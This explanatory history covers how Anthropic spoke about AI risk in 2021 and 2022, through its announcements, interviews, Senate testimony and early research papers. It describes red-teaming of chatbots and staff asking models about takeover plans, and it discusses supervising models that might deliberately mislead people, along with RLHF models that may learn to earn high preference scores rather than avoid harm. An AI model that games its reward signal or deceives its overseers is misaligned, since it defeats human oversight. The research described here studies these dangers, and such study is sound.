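# Anthropic's low public profile on AI risk in 2021 and 2022

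## What was Anthropic in its first two years?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot Claude. Former employees of OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, valuing the company at more than a trillion dollars. The founders later wrote that they started Anthropic because they thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution had, and they were not confident that this would go well. For two years they said little about that fear to the general public. During that time Anthropic published research papers, but its founders gave few interviews, and it did not release the first Claude model, which it trained in 2022. Anthropic first fully stated its beliefs about the danger in *Core views on AI safety* (Core Views from here on), an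 essay published on 8 March 2023.

### The founders and their work at OpenAI

Anthropic has seven co-founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, names them as Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

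Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has a doctorate in physics. He joined OpenAI in 2016, became vice president of research and helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that write by predicting how a text continues. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and McCandlish led the research on scaling laws, discussed below. Brown was first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Clark worked on policy. Olah worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer.

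Some lists add an eighth founder, Ben Mann, who also helped develop GPT-3 and has been at Anthropic since it began. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the 2026 filing leaves him out of the group that votes the founders' controlling share, though a company spokesperson said it was still fair to call him a co-founder.

GPT-3 was the group's best-known work. It had about 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and OpenAI presented it in May 2020 as the most powerful language model to date. According to Core Views, the team that became Anthropic led its training. In a 2024 company video, as transcribed by Coconote, one of the founders recalled that they had all come to work closely together on GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3.

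The people who left OpenAI with worries about powerful AI had done a good deal to make AI more powerful, and they had also done safety research. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment, it listed the team's earlier work, which included GPT-3 and the scaling laws as well as two safety papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Learning from Human Preferences*. *Learning from Human Preferences* helped to establish reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate more highly.

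OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Perrigo writes that the first group was Amodei and six senior staff, and that seven more people soon followed from OpenAI.

Amodei explained the break in a July 2023 interview, Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said the group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers put more computing power into them, and that computing power alone would not give a model good values. Personal reasons may also have played a part. One person who spoke with him in 2020 told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and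 its president, Greg Brockman. Amodei said only that he and his co-founders trusted each other.

### Scaling laws

The belief about computing power came from a set of measurements. A language model learns by guessing the next fragment of a text, called a token, billions of times. Its *loss* measures how badly it guesses, and is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. A *scaling law* is an equation for how the loss falls as developers enlarge the model, give it more text, or use more computing power ("compute") to train it.

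Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from the web. The losses fell along a smooth curve, a power law. For model size it reads

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $N_c$ a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. In other words, each doubling takes off roughly 5 per cent, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Data and compute follow curves of the same kind, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050, so long as nothing else is in short supply. The design of the network mattered surprisingly little. With the number of parameters held fixed, the ratio of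 its width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

These returns are modest. On the compute curve, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. The regularity of the trend impressed the researchers. It held over more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of flattening at the top of the range, though it has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. A laboratory could therefore train a few small, cheap models and extend the line to predict roughly the loss of a large, expensive one. Kaplan and colleagues also found that most of any increase in compute should go to model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times larger and not quite twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the building of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. GPT-3 had more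 than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in Kaplan's study.

Anthropic's Core Views explains how the curve leads to a forecast of rapid progress. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Training still cost far less than scientific projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was room for several more years of growth. If more compute brings general improvements in ability, AI systems might equal people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. In 2019 the founders still saw possible "walls" that might stop this, including logical reasoning, long-term memory and handling images as well as text. By 2023 they thought AI had overcome several of them.

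The argument is weakest where it infers ability from loss, the measure of how well a model guesses the next token. A scaling law predicts loss, but not the size at which a model will be able to write a working program or explain a piece of chemistry, and Core Views describes large models as changing in sudden and unpredictable ways. Scaling laws are also only fits to past experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls them local empirical models, because different training conditions can give different slopes. Anthropic conceded that its whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded" and that working on AI might have biased its staff. But it thought the picture was more likely right than wrong, and its argument that the world should prepare required only a reasonable chance of the picture being right.

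### The vocabulary of AI risk

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a whole society or worse, for instance by helping an attacker make and spread a deadly virus. *Existential risk* is the part that threatens humanity's survival or future. In the Fortune interview, Amodei ordered the dangers by how soon they might arrive. Bias and misinformation were already present. Misuse of models that are good at biology or engineering might be a couple of years away. Systems that act on their own and are hard to stop would come later, and existential risk was the furthest off.

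*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a chatbot has a small alignment failure if it tells users their bad business plan is excellent because people gave high ratings to flattering answers in training. Anthropic used chess to explain the larger worry that people may one day be unable to spot an AI system's mistakes, just as a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

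*Capabilities research* makes AI systems better at tasks in general, rather than safer. One example is a method for training the same language model with half the compute. Capabilities research is not always easy to separate from safety research. RLHF makes a model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model more pleasant to use and easier to sell. People in AI safety have long argued over whether inventing it was really safety research, and Anthropic held that it was.

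A *frontier model* is among the most capable models that exist at the time, as GPT-3 was in 2020. Anthropic's founders justified the company's existence by arguing that some dangers appear only in very capable systems and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers need frontier models to study. Building frontier models for this research may also speed up the technology Anthropic fears, and Core Views calls this a difficult trade-off.

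*Race dynamics* are the pressure on each developer to move faster and test less because others are moving fast. For example, a laboratory that planned six months of safety tests might cut them to two on hearing that a rival is about to launch. In his conversations with Perrigo, Amodei compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent. Similarly, each laboratory may prefer that everyone be careful but still have reason not to be the only careful one.

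### Size and legal form

Anthropic was small throughout this period. It had around 40 people in April 2022, when it announced its second large investment, and about 50 that summer, by Perrigo's count. It had no product on sale. In March 2022, the host of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* introduced it as a research company that would create commercial value "down the road". It was well funded for its size, raising $704 million across its Series A in 2021 and Series B in 2022.

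Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Such a company can have shareholders and make profits like any other, but Anthropic's 2026 filing says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its founding certificate. This gives the board some protection from shareholder lawsuits if it delays a profitable product for safety reasons. The legal form does little to enforce caution, however, and Perrigo notes that it is unclear whether members of the public could sue the board for neglecting safety.

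Anthropic's stated purpose in its 2021 certificate was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted that wording from documents Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. Anthropic later changed it, and the 2026 version has "the long-term benefit of humanity". Neither version mentions a danger. Willison also notes that a public benefit corporation, unlike a non-profit, does not have to file annual public documents with the US tax authority. As a private company, Anthropic could choose to disclose little about itself in these years.

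### Timeline, December 2020 to March 2023

Anthropic wrote in Core Views that it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, but Perrigo wrote that the company finished training it that summer. The dates for the events of November 2022 and the launch of Claude come from Singh (2026), *Anthropic*, a history of the company published in the Indian magazine Open.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Dario Amodei tells OpenAI's staff that he is leaving, and OpenAI announces it on 29 December. Six senior colleagues resign at about the same time. |
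| January 2021 | The group founds Anthropic. |
| 28 May 2021 | Anthropic announces its Series A, $124 million. |
| December 2021 | Anthropic publishes its first research papers, on making language models helpful and harmless and on the inner workings of small models. |
| April 2022 | Anthropic announces its Series B, $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, leads the round. |
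| Spring to summer 2022 | Anthropic trains the first Claude and does not release it. |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy. |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic publishes Core Views. |
| March 2023 | Anthropic formally introduces Claude, which partners including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo have been testing for months. |

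## What did Anthropic say in public about AI risk, and to whom?

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic described the dangers of AI differently to different audiences. It told the general public that it wanted AI to be reliable. Its founders discussed a possible threat to humanity with audiences that already followed AI safety, and one of them spoke to senators about testing, bias and China. Existential risk could also come up over lunch at the office.

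### The general public

Anthropic announced itself on 28 May 2021, about five months after it was founded, with the news of its Series A. An entry on the EA Forum even gives May 2021 as its founding date. (The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, and an early source of money and staff for AI safety.) In the announcement, Anthropic called itself "an AI safety and research company" and said it would develop large AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust", to which the headline added "reliable".

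Anthropic did not define these words there. Roughly, people can direct a steerable system, and researchers can see how an interpretable one reaches its answers. A robust system keeps working in unfamiliar situations, and a reliable one rarely fails. An engineer might want much the same from a train's brakes. AI safety researchers would have connected the list to a central fear in their field, a powerful system that people cannot steer, but Anthropic did not make that connection explicit. It described its safety work as research into making large models more reliable and easier to interpret, and into building more human feedback into their development and use. It gave no example of what could go wrong, and the word "risk" appears only once, in the name of an investor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

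Dario Amodei's statement in the announcement was hopeful. He wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and to deploy them in a way that benefits people. A reader unaware of the founders' worries could have thought Anthropic simply wanted AI to work better.

The Series B announcement of April 2022 was more specific. Anthropic now had a year of research to describe, including an analysis of sudden changes in the performance of large language models, which it said demonstrated "the need for studying safety issues at scale". It wanted models with better built-in "safeguards", and tools for looking inside the models to confirm that the safeguards worked. Amodei said the company would examine "the unpredictable ways in which capabilities and safety issues can emerge at-scale". A reader could gather that large models sometimes surprise their developers, but not whether the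 results could be as minor as a rude chatbot or as serious as a mass-casualty attack. "Risk" again occurs only in the name of the same investor. The closest the announcement comes to "harm" is the phrase "helpful and harmless", which describes how Anthropic wanted its models to behave.

Reporters covered the launch largely as a story about money and a falling-out. The Financial Times used the headline "Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism", and TechCrunch's headline gave the new company "$124M to burn". Kelsey Piper also wrote about it in Vox's Future Perfect newsletter. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) also used "Schism" as a subheading, above a list of the people who had left OpenAI. The article did not mention catastrophe, but it was sceptical about Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation,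 pointing out that nobody audits or certifies the benefit.

Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) is more revealing, because its writer tried to identify the founders' worries. The writer explained that GPT-3 and similar models absorb harmful biases from internet text, and that the models' complexity makes those biases hard to find. This was "likely why" the Amodeis wanted reliable, interpretable and steerable systems. The guess was sensible, and the founders did care about bias, but it left out their larger fear. The writer also noted that few details were available about how the company would carry out its plans. Daniela Amodei said the team would concentrate on research for a few months and hoped "to have more to share later this year". The first papers came out that December.

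Anthropic made little effort to bring people to its website either. When the host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast asked in March 2022 where listeners could find the company's work, Daniela Amodei recommended the site but did not know whether everything was on it. Dario Amodei said they had several papers out and were about to post the links. "We are relatively low key," he added. Anthropic did more to reach specialists. It released about 15 hours of video lectures with its first interpretability paper, and it also released software so that researchers elsewhere could take up the work.

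Anthropic said nothing to the general public about catastrophe, at least in its two big announcements. It used the word "safety" to describe itself but left readers to decide what the word covered.

### People who already followed AI safety

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that funds work on AI safety and other large-scale risks. About eleven minutes into its two-hour podcast interview with the Amodeis, the host, Lucas Perry, asked whether "AI existential safety" had a place in their work. Dario Amodei said it was "part of the motivation for what we do". He guessed that most listeners already knew the argument, but he summarized it. As developers make AI systems more and more powerful, he said, the systems may at some point become more capable than humans and may also act largely on their own towards goals. If developers have not brought that behavior into line with what people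 want, the systems could do "something really scary that we can't stop" and, at the extreme, threaten humanity.

By March 2022, a year before Core Views, Anthropic's chief executive had described existential risk in a public interview, though guardedly. He said the argument for it had many steps and seemed "at least potentially legitimate" in the long term, but he doubted that talking about it a lot had much value. He gave no date for systems that could pose this risk, no probability of disaster, and no forecast like the ten-year one in Core Views.

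Most of the conversation was about how to work on a distant problem with the models of the day. Amodei proposed treating them as a laboratory, because they already had some of the properties that people feared in later systems. They were open-ended, so users could ask about anything, and their makers could not predict the replies. For example, hundreds of people might use a model for days before anyone asked about cricket, and until then nobody would know whether it understood the game. Mistakes about cricket are harmless, but many other topics could go untested in the same way, and a model might turn out to be sympathetic to neo-Nazi views.

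He also said that a model's abilities can appear abruptly, even though its loss falls smoothly as the model grows. A model with five billion parameters may get every three-digit addition problem wrong, while one with a hundred billion gets 70 or 80 per cent right. Amodei compared this with the worry that AI might change very fast as it nears human level. He was not sure the comparison was correct, but he wanted researchers to study sudden change in small systems before they met it in powerful ones.

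Anthropic included the same finding in its Series B announcement the following month. On the podcast it was described as a small working model of how advanced AI might escape human control, and in the announcement as a reason to study "safety issues". The science had not changed in those few weeks, so the difference came from how much the company expected each audience to know, or how much it wanted to tell them.

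Daniela Amodei described how the company red-teamed its models, deliberately trying to get bad behaviour out of them. Anthropic's scientists would ask a model how it would take over the world, to see whether it might develop a master plan, while outside contractors asked it how to poison a neighbour's dog. She told the story to show why testers should come from varied backgrounds, but it also shows that people at Anthropic were checking for a takeover plan when the company's press releases contained no hint of that risk.

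She called the phrase about "reliable, interpretable, steerable" systems the company's "boilerplate" mission. She said that some of the roughly 35 staff identified as effective altruists and were especially worried about long-term harm from AI, while others cared more about harm that was already happening or close. She thought the two views were compatible. Her brother said that "blind pessimism" and "blind optimism" were the least useful attitudes, the first because it is meant to frighten people and the second because it makes them complacent. He said the most Anthropic could do might be to raise the chance of things going well by a very small amount.

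Probably not many people heard the interview. Three years later, the Future of Life Institute's page for the episode on Zencastr, a podcast platform, showed about 2,400 plays, though that may leave out listeners on other services. The Amodeis also spent part of the interview describing jobs at Anthropic, because the company was short of engineers.

Chris Olah had spoken to a similar audience in August 2021, a few months after the launch. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that grew out of effective altruism and advises people on careers that might do a lot of good, interviewed him twice. *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* is about interpretability and Anthropic's research plans. Olah said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what neural networks do, everybody would be falling over themselves to find out how it worked. A summary on the Longterm Wiki,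 an online reference work, lists what success in interpretability could mean for avoiding an AI catastrophe as one of the topics. The summary is thin evidence of what Olah himself said, but it suggests that the subject came up. The second interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, was mostly about careers and how to explain research clearly.

Anthropic's founders spoke briefly and cautiously about catastrophe, but by early 2022 anyone who followed AI safety closely could learn that existential risk was one of the reasons the company existed.

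### Officials

Jack Clark testified before the US Senate's commerce committee on 29 September 2022. He appeared as a co-founder of Anthropic, though he also sat on the federal National AI Advisory Committee. The hearing was about how the country could keep its lead in computing after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which funded chip factories and research.

*How testing and experimental infrastructure will let the United States take advantage*, Clark's written testimony (2022), includes a section on the need for testing. He wrote that many AI applications had "well-documented risks and biases", which are hard to identify and can lead people to deploy systems that behave unfairly or harmfully. He proposed testing systems before and after release, with help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. He cited *Gender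 Shades*, a study that found harmful biases in commercial facial recognition and prompted NIST to make its own tests more detailed. The testimony does not mention AI escaping human control or threatening humanity.

Clark also wrote that developers sometimes learn only from users what their models can do, citing Anthropic's paper on the sudden appearance of new abilities. When OpenAI released GPT-3, for example, outsiders discovered that it could do some basic computer programming. Clark used this to argue for a national system of public tests. He told senators that new AI models were like Swiss Army knives whose makers don't know all the tools until they have built the knife and spent a long time trying it out.

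Much of the rest concerned China. Clark noted that Huawei had published the first public replication of GPT-3 less than a year after OpenAI described the original, and that Chinese researchers led in software that recognises the same person on different security cameras. He supported a National AI Research Resource, a shared computing facility that would let university researchers run experiments closer in size to those in industry. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, described the hearing as a call from the witnesses for America to speed up to stay ahead of China. This was an awkward setting for a company that feared a race between AI developers, though Clark had asked for more measurement and testing as well as more investment.

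Clark gave a sharper warning when Senator Gary Peters asked about cybersecurity, according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2024). He replied that groups abroad were using AI for offensive purposes, and that without a clear sense of their abilities "we could get surprised, which is not what any of us want". The warning was about attackers, and the senators could hear it without knowing that Clark's colleagues worried about the AI itself.

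The topic of the hearing explains part of this. Senators had invited Clark to discuss chips and competition, so he had little reason to bring up human extinction. Yet he chose which risks to put in his written testimony, and some of his questions went well beyond bias. He asked which experiments should be allowed to use large amounts of the proposed facility's computing power, and how the government should test the systems that came out of them. A person worried about catastrophe would want answers to both. Clark wrote that it would be valuable to work on such questions "in public, rather than in private" as most companies did, but he did not mention catastrophe, the reason Anthropic found most pressing.

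Clark did show the senators writing by an Anthropic model, which the public had not seen. He disclosed in a footnote that the model had written the conclusion of his testimony, apart from a few changes of his own.

Anthropic also wrote to governments. It answered a request for comments from the task force planning the research resource, and Clark cited that reply when discussing how to test new systems. *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022) was written as evidence for a British review of the country's future computing needs. Clark and his colleague Jared Mueller helped write it, as did a researcher from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic was also helping NIST with a framework for managing AI risk, although the company's policy team was then "1.5 people".

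Some contact with Washington was private. Ivan Vendrov, who joined Anthropic in a junior role in late 2022, recalls a visit before he took the job in his memoir, *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026). He told a co-founder, whom he does not name, that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. According to Vendrov, the co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that he spoke to them regularly and had their trust.

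Vendrov wrote down very little at the time, and he warns that he is giving the gist of conversations from memory and has changed some identifying details. The co-founder was also trying to recruit him, and so had a reason to make these connections sound good. Still, Clark's committee seat and the work with NIST make regular contact easy to believe. We don't know what the co-founder told these people about catastrophe. Anthropic said a lot about AI in its public dealings with Congress but did not mention the worst that AI might do, though it may have done so in private meetings.

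### Staff

Inside the company, people spoke more freely. Vendrov recalls a lunch at which someone said they were all there because they were worried about "x-risk" (existential risk). One of Vendrov's teammates was not so sure, and said some of them thought the technology was really cool and wanted to build things with it. There was an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded, and the conversation moved on.

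A remembered exchange between two people cannot show how many employees held either view. Vendrov says his memories lean towards emotionally intense moments and cover only October 2022 to May 2023, which is partly after the quiet period ended. But the first speaker assumed that the whole table shared the worry, and the pause suggests that disagreeing was slightly out of place. This fits what Daniela Amodei had said in public some months earlier about the effective altruists on her staff. The teammate belonged to neither of the groups she had described, since he was there because of the technology rather than out of concern about either kind of harm.

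## What did the research papers say about danger?

Anthropic's motto in these years was "show, don't tell", and it mostly showed research. Anyone could read the papers, but Anthropic wrote them for other AI researchers. They mentioned future danger, usually in a sentence or two near the beginning or end. In 2021 the researchers wrote of "truly devastating results" from more powerful systems, and in 2022 of models that might mislead people on purpose. Most of their experiments measured smaller failures that they could study in the models they had at the time, such as insults, bias and wrong answers. The largest of those models had 52 billion parameters, about a third as many as GPT-3.

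### Training a well-behaved assistant

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) asked in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, one of the company's first papers, whether simple methods could make a general-purpose chatbot "helpful, honest, and harmless". They gave their starkest warning in the first paragraph, where they wrote that current models can be hard to understand, predict and control, and that the outcome could be "truly devastating" if later systems have more power and more users. They did not describe the devastation there, so a reader could have imagined anything from a financial crash to human extinction.

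The simplest method the researchers tried was a prompt, a text that the model reads before the user's question. It was 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. They tested it on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones, but with it they tended to write less. The prompt confused small models and made them worse at programming, but the two largest became slightly better at it. Researchers call a loss of ability from methods like this an "alignment tax", and it was very small for the large models.

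Askell and colleagues also considered the possibility of failure, writing that if they and others kept getting stuck, this would be a persuasive argument for spending more on alignment and for "more cautious norms around scaling up and deploying models". An AI system that people cannot correct is one of the oldest worries in AI safety, but they raised it only in an appendix, where they discussed adding a fourth quality, "handleable", for an assistant that always responds to people's feedback and follows instructions as people meant them.

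The next step was RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described the whole process:

1. The researchers start with a language model that already behaves roughly like an assistant, because they have trained it to act as if it had read the 14 conversations.
2. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, chat with the model. At each turn they see two possible replies and choose the more helpful one. In separate sessions they try to provoke the model and choose the more harmful reply. Anthropic collected about 118,000 choices of the first kind and 44,000 of the second.
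3. The researchers train a second model, the *preference model*, to predict these choices. It gives every reply a score.
4. The assistant writes replies to thousands of prompts and the preference model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A small penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the model it started as.
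5. Crowdworkers chat with the improved assistant, and the researchers use the new choices to train both models again. Anthropic did this about once a week for five weeks.

The scores in step 3 correspond to probabilities. If reply A has score $s_A$ and reply B has score $s_B$, the preference model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

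Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance. If A scores one point higher, its chance rises to about 73 per cent.

RLHF worked well. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, although Bai and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold for real tasks. After RLHF, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability, while larger ones did better on almost every standard test. RLHF on ordinary conversation even improved models already trained to write code.

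The method also has a weakness that matters for more powerful systems. It rewards whatever people like, and people can like things that are false. Crowdworkers often chose replies containing web addresses that did not work. In one test about how American presidential elections work, the preference model strongly favoured a fluent, confident answer that got some of the numbers wrong over one that honestly said it did not know. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63 per cent of the time.

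Bai and colleagues worried that their models might be aligned only "on the surface", with harmful tendencies that could appear in subtler situations. Their strongest warning about the future was that as AI spreads and grows more powerful, "the cost of mistakes and misunderstandings may grow immensely". They were more specific about misuse, noting that the same training could serve censorship, fraud or misinformation, and that anyone who can reward a model for being harmless can reverse the reward. Researchers had once done this to GPT-2 by accident, when a bug flipped the sign of the reward and the model learned to write negative text.

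In December 2022 Anthropic replaced some of the human judges with an AI model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with assistants that researchers had trained on human choices about helpfulness alone. For harmlessness it used feedback from an AI model that followed a short list of written principles, the "constitution". This saves money and spares people from reading unpleasant text, but Anthropic also had a longer-term reason. It explained in Core Views that an AI system might fool people into approving misleading advice, and that people might be unable to judge the work of very capable systems at all. It thought the only answer was for AI systems to do part of the supervising.

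### Abilities that nobody planned

A developer also needs to know what a model can do. Dario Amodei's podcast example of models that suddenly learn to add came from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), published the month before the podcast. The paper collects examples of such jumps from several laboratories. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got only 8 per cent of three-digit sums right, while the full model got 80 per cent. Gopher, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, showed a similar jump on a broad exam with four choices per question. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters did little better than guessing, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent.

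Ganguli and colleagues compared this mix of smooth average progress and sudden new abilities to the weather, since a season's average temperature is easier to predict than a particular day's. Their examples were harmless, but they pointed out that dangerous abilities might also appear suddenly, without showing up in the smaller models researchers had tested first.

Ganguli and colleagues also tested Anthropic's language models on an ability that nobody had set out to give them, predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime. They compared the models with COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on the same risk and that journalists at ProPublica had found inaccurate and racially biased. The researchers gave the models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The largest model was right 63 per cent of the time, close to COMPAS's 66 per cent. When the description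 included race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting a new crime was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Leaving race out lowered the model's ratio to 1.5.

Anthropic did not think anyone should use a language model for this. The researchers chose the task because it was so clearly objectionable, and they thought large models probably had other harmful skills that nobody had found yet. The experiment is evidence that a model can have abilities its makers never looked for. It is weaker evidence of sudden change, because accuracy and bias both rose fairly steadily with model size.

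Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws make a very large investment look safe to companies, because the returns on a larger model become roughly predictable. About a year after GPT-3, companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States announced a burst of models of similar size. Ganguli and colleagues expected "a proliferation of actors building ever-larger models", with strong reasons to release them despite harms that nobody could predict. They wanted policymakers to read this description of race dynamics. They recommended more computing power for universities, better testing, and experiments with company boards that include members from outside business.

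The papers listed harms that were nearly all familiar, including hateful chatbots, leaked personal data and disinformation. They came closest to the founders' larger fear in recommending that researchers study sudden jumps in ability, which "might be especially important for future AI safety issues". Someone who already knew the argument about existential risk would have recognized the reference, but most officials probably would not have.

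### Red teaming: the effect of size and training

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked whether models become easier or harder to provoke into bad behaviour as they grow, and whether safety training changes the answer. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get something harmful out of a chatbot. Each worker talked to a randomly chosen model without knowing which one it was. The models came in three sizes, of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four versions:

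- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to show it the format;
- the same model with the 14-conversation prompt;
- a version that wrote 16 replies and offered only the two that the preference model rated least harmful;
- a model trained with RLHF.

The prompt made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers because it had reduced toxicity in the 2021 tests. But those tests used a fixed list of prompts, while the crowdworkers could adapt. The version that filtered its own replies was the hardest to provoke, apparently because it often dodged the question. Larger RLHF models were harder to provoke than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference for the other three versions.

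The RLHF result was the most encouraging, but it depends on how success is measured. It appears in scores from the same preference model that Anthropic had used to train the RLHF models to score highly. The crowdworkers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with model size. The larger models may therefore have partly become better at earning high scores rather than at avoiding harm. Even by the preference model's scores, every version still produced some harmful replies.

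In the most common attacks, crowdworkers tried to draw out discrimination, hate speech, encouragement of violence, bullying, or help with lying and cheating. Some asked about weapons or illegal drugs, but the researchers did not know whether those workers knew enough to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations in future. So Anthropic could learn a lot from the experiment about how often its models were offensive, but much less about whether they could help someone cause a catastrophe.

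Ganguli and colleagues wrote that as systems become more capable, red teaming "may surface increasingly undesirable harms". They also argued for openness, noting that most organisations have strong reasons to hide embarrassing results, and that it will be hard to warn others about systems that do not exist yet unless developers can discuss their tests in public and in detail. Anthropic was more open on this subject than its low public profile would suggest. It released the whole set of attacks, after removing possible personal information, even though someone could use it to train a more harmful model.

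### Models that might mislead people

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. Crowdworkers who can recognise an insult, for example, may miss a subtle mistake in advanced chemistry. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wrote that supervision must keep working even when models are "acting intentionally to mislead us", and that people would probably have to get trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models. Anthropic's researchers were now describing an AI system as a possible adversary, which the company's press releases never did.

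No model of the time knew more than the best human experts, so the researchers used a method called *sandwiching*, which Cotra had proposed in 2021. They looked for tasks on which the model was better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then tried to get good answers out of the model without help from experts, and the researchers checked the answers afterwards. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound advice from a model that had read both medical journals and quack websites. If they could learn to tell sound advice from quackery, the same technique might help people supervise a system more capable than any doctor.

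In the experiment, participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Some questions came from specialist exams. Others were about a 5,000-word story, which the participants had only five minutes to read. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of experts. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
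|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants learned to trust the model on simple facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it the same question in several ways to see whether its answers contradicted each other.

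The experiment had only five participants per task, and the researchers left out one from each because that person did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could give to people supervising a truly superhuman system. When the participants' combined vote showed the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time on the exam questions and 88 per cent on the stories. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use. The model was not trying to deceive anyone, so the experiment did not test the danger they had raised at the start.

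Another way to catch a misleading model would be to look inside it. Neural networks consist of many small units called neurons. In language models, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to interpret. Neurons that stand for a single idea, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, seem to be rare. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built very small networks to find out why.

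Their networks had to squeeze a list of features $x$ into a smaller number of dimensions and then rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

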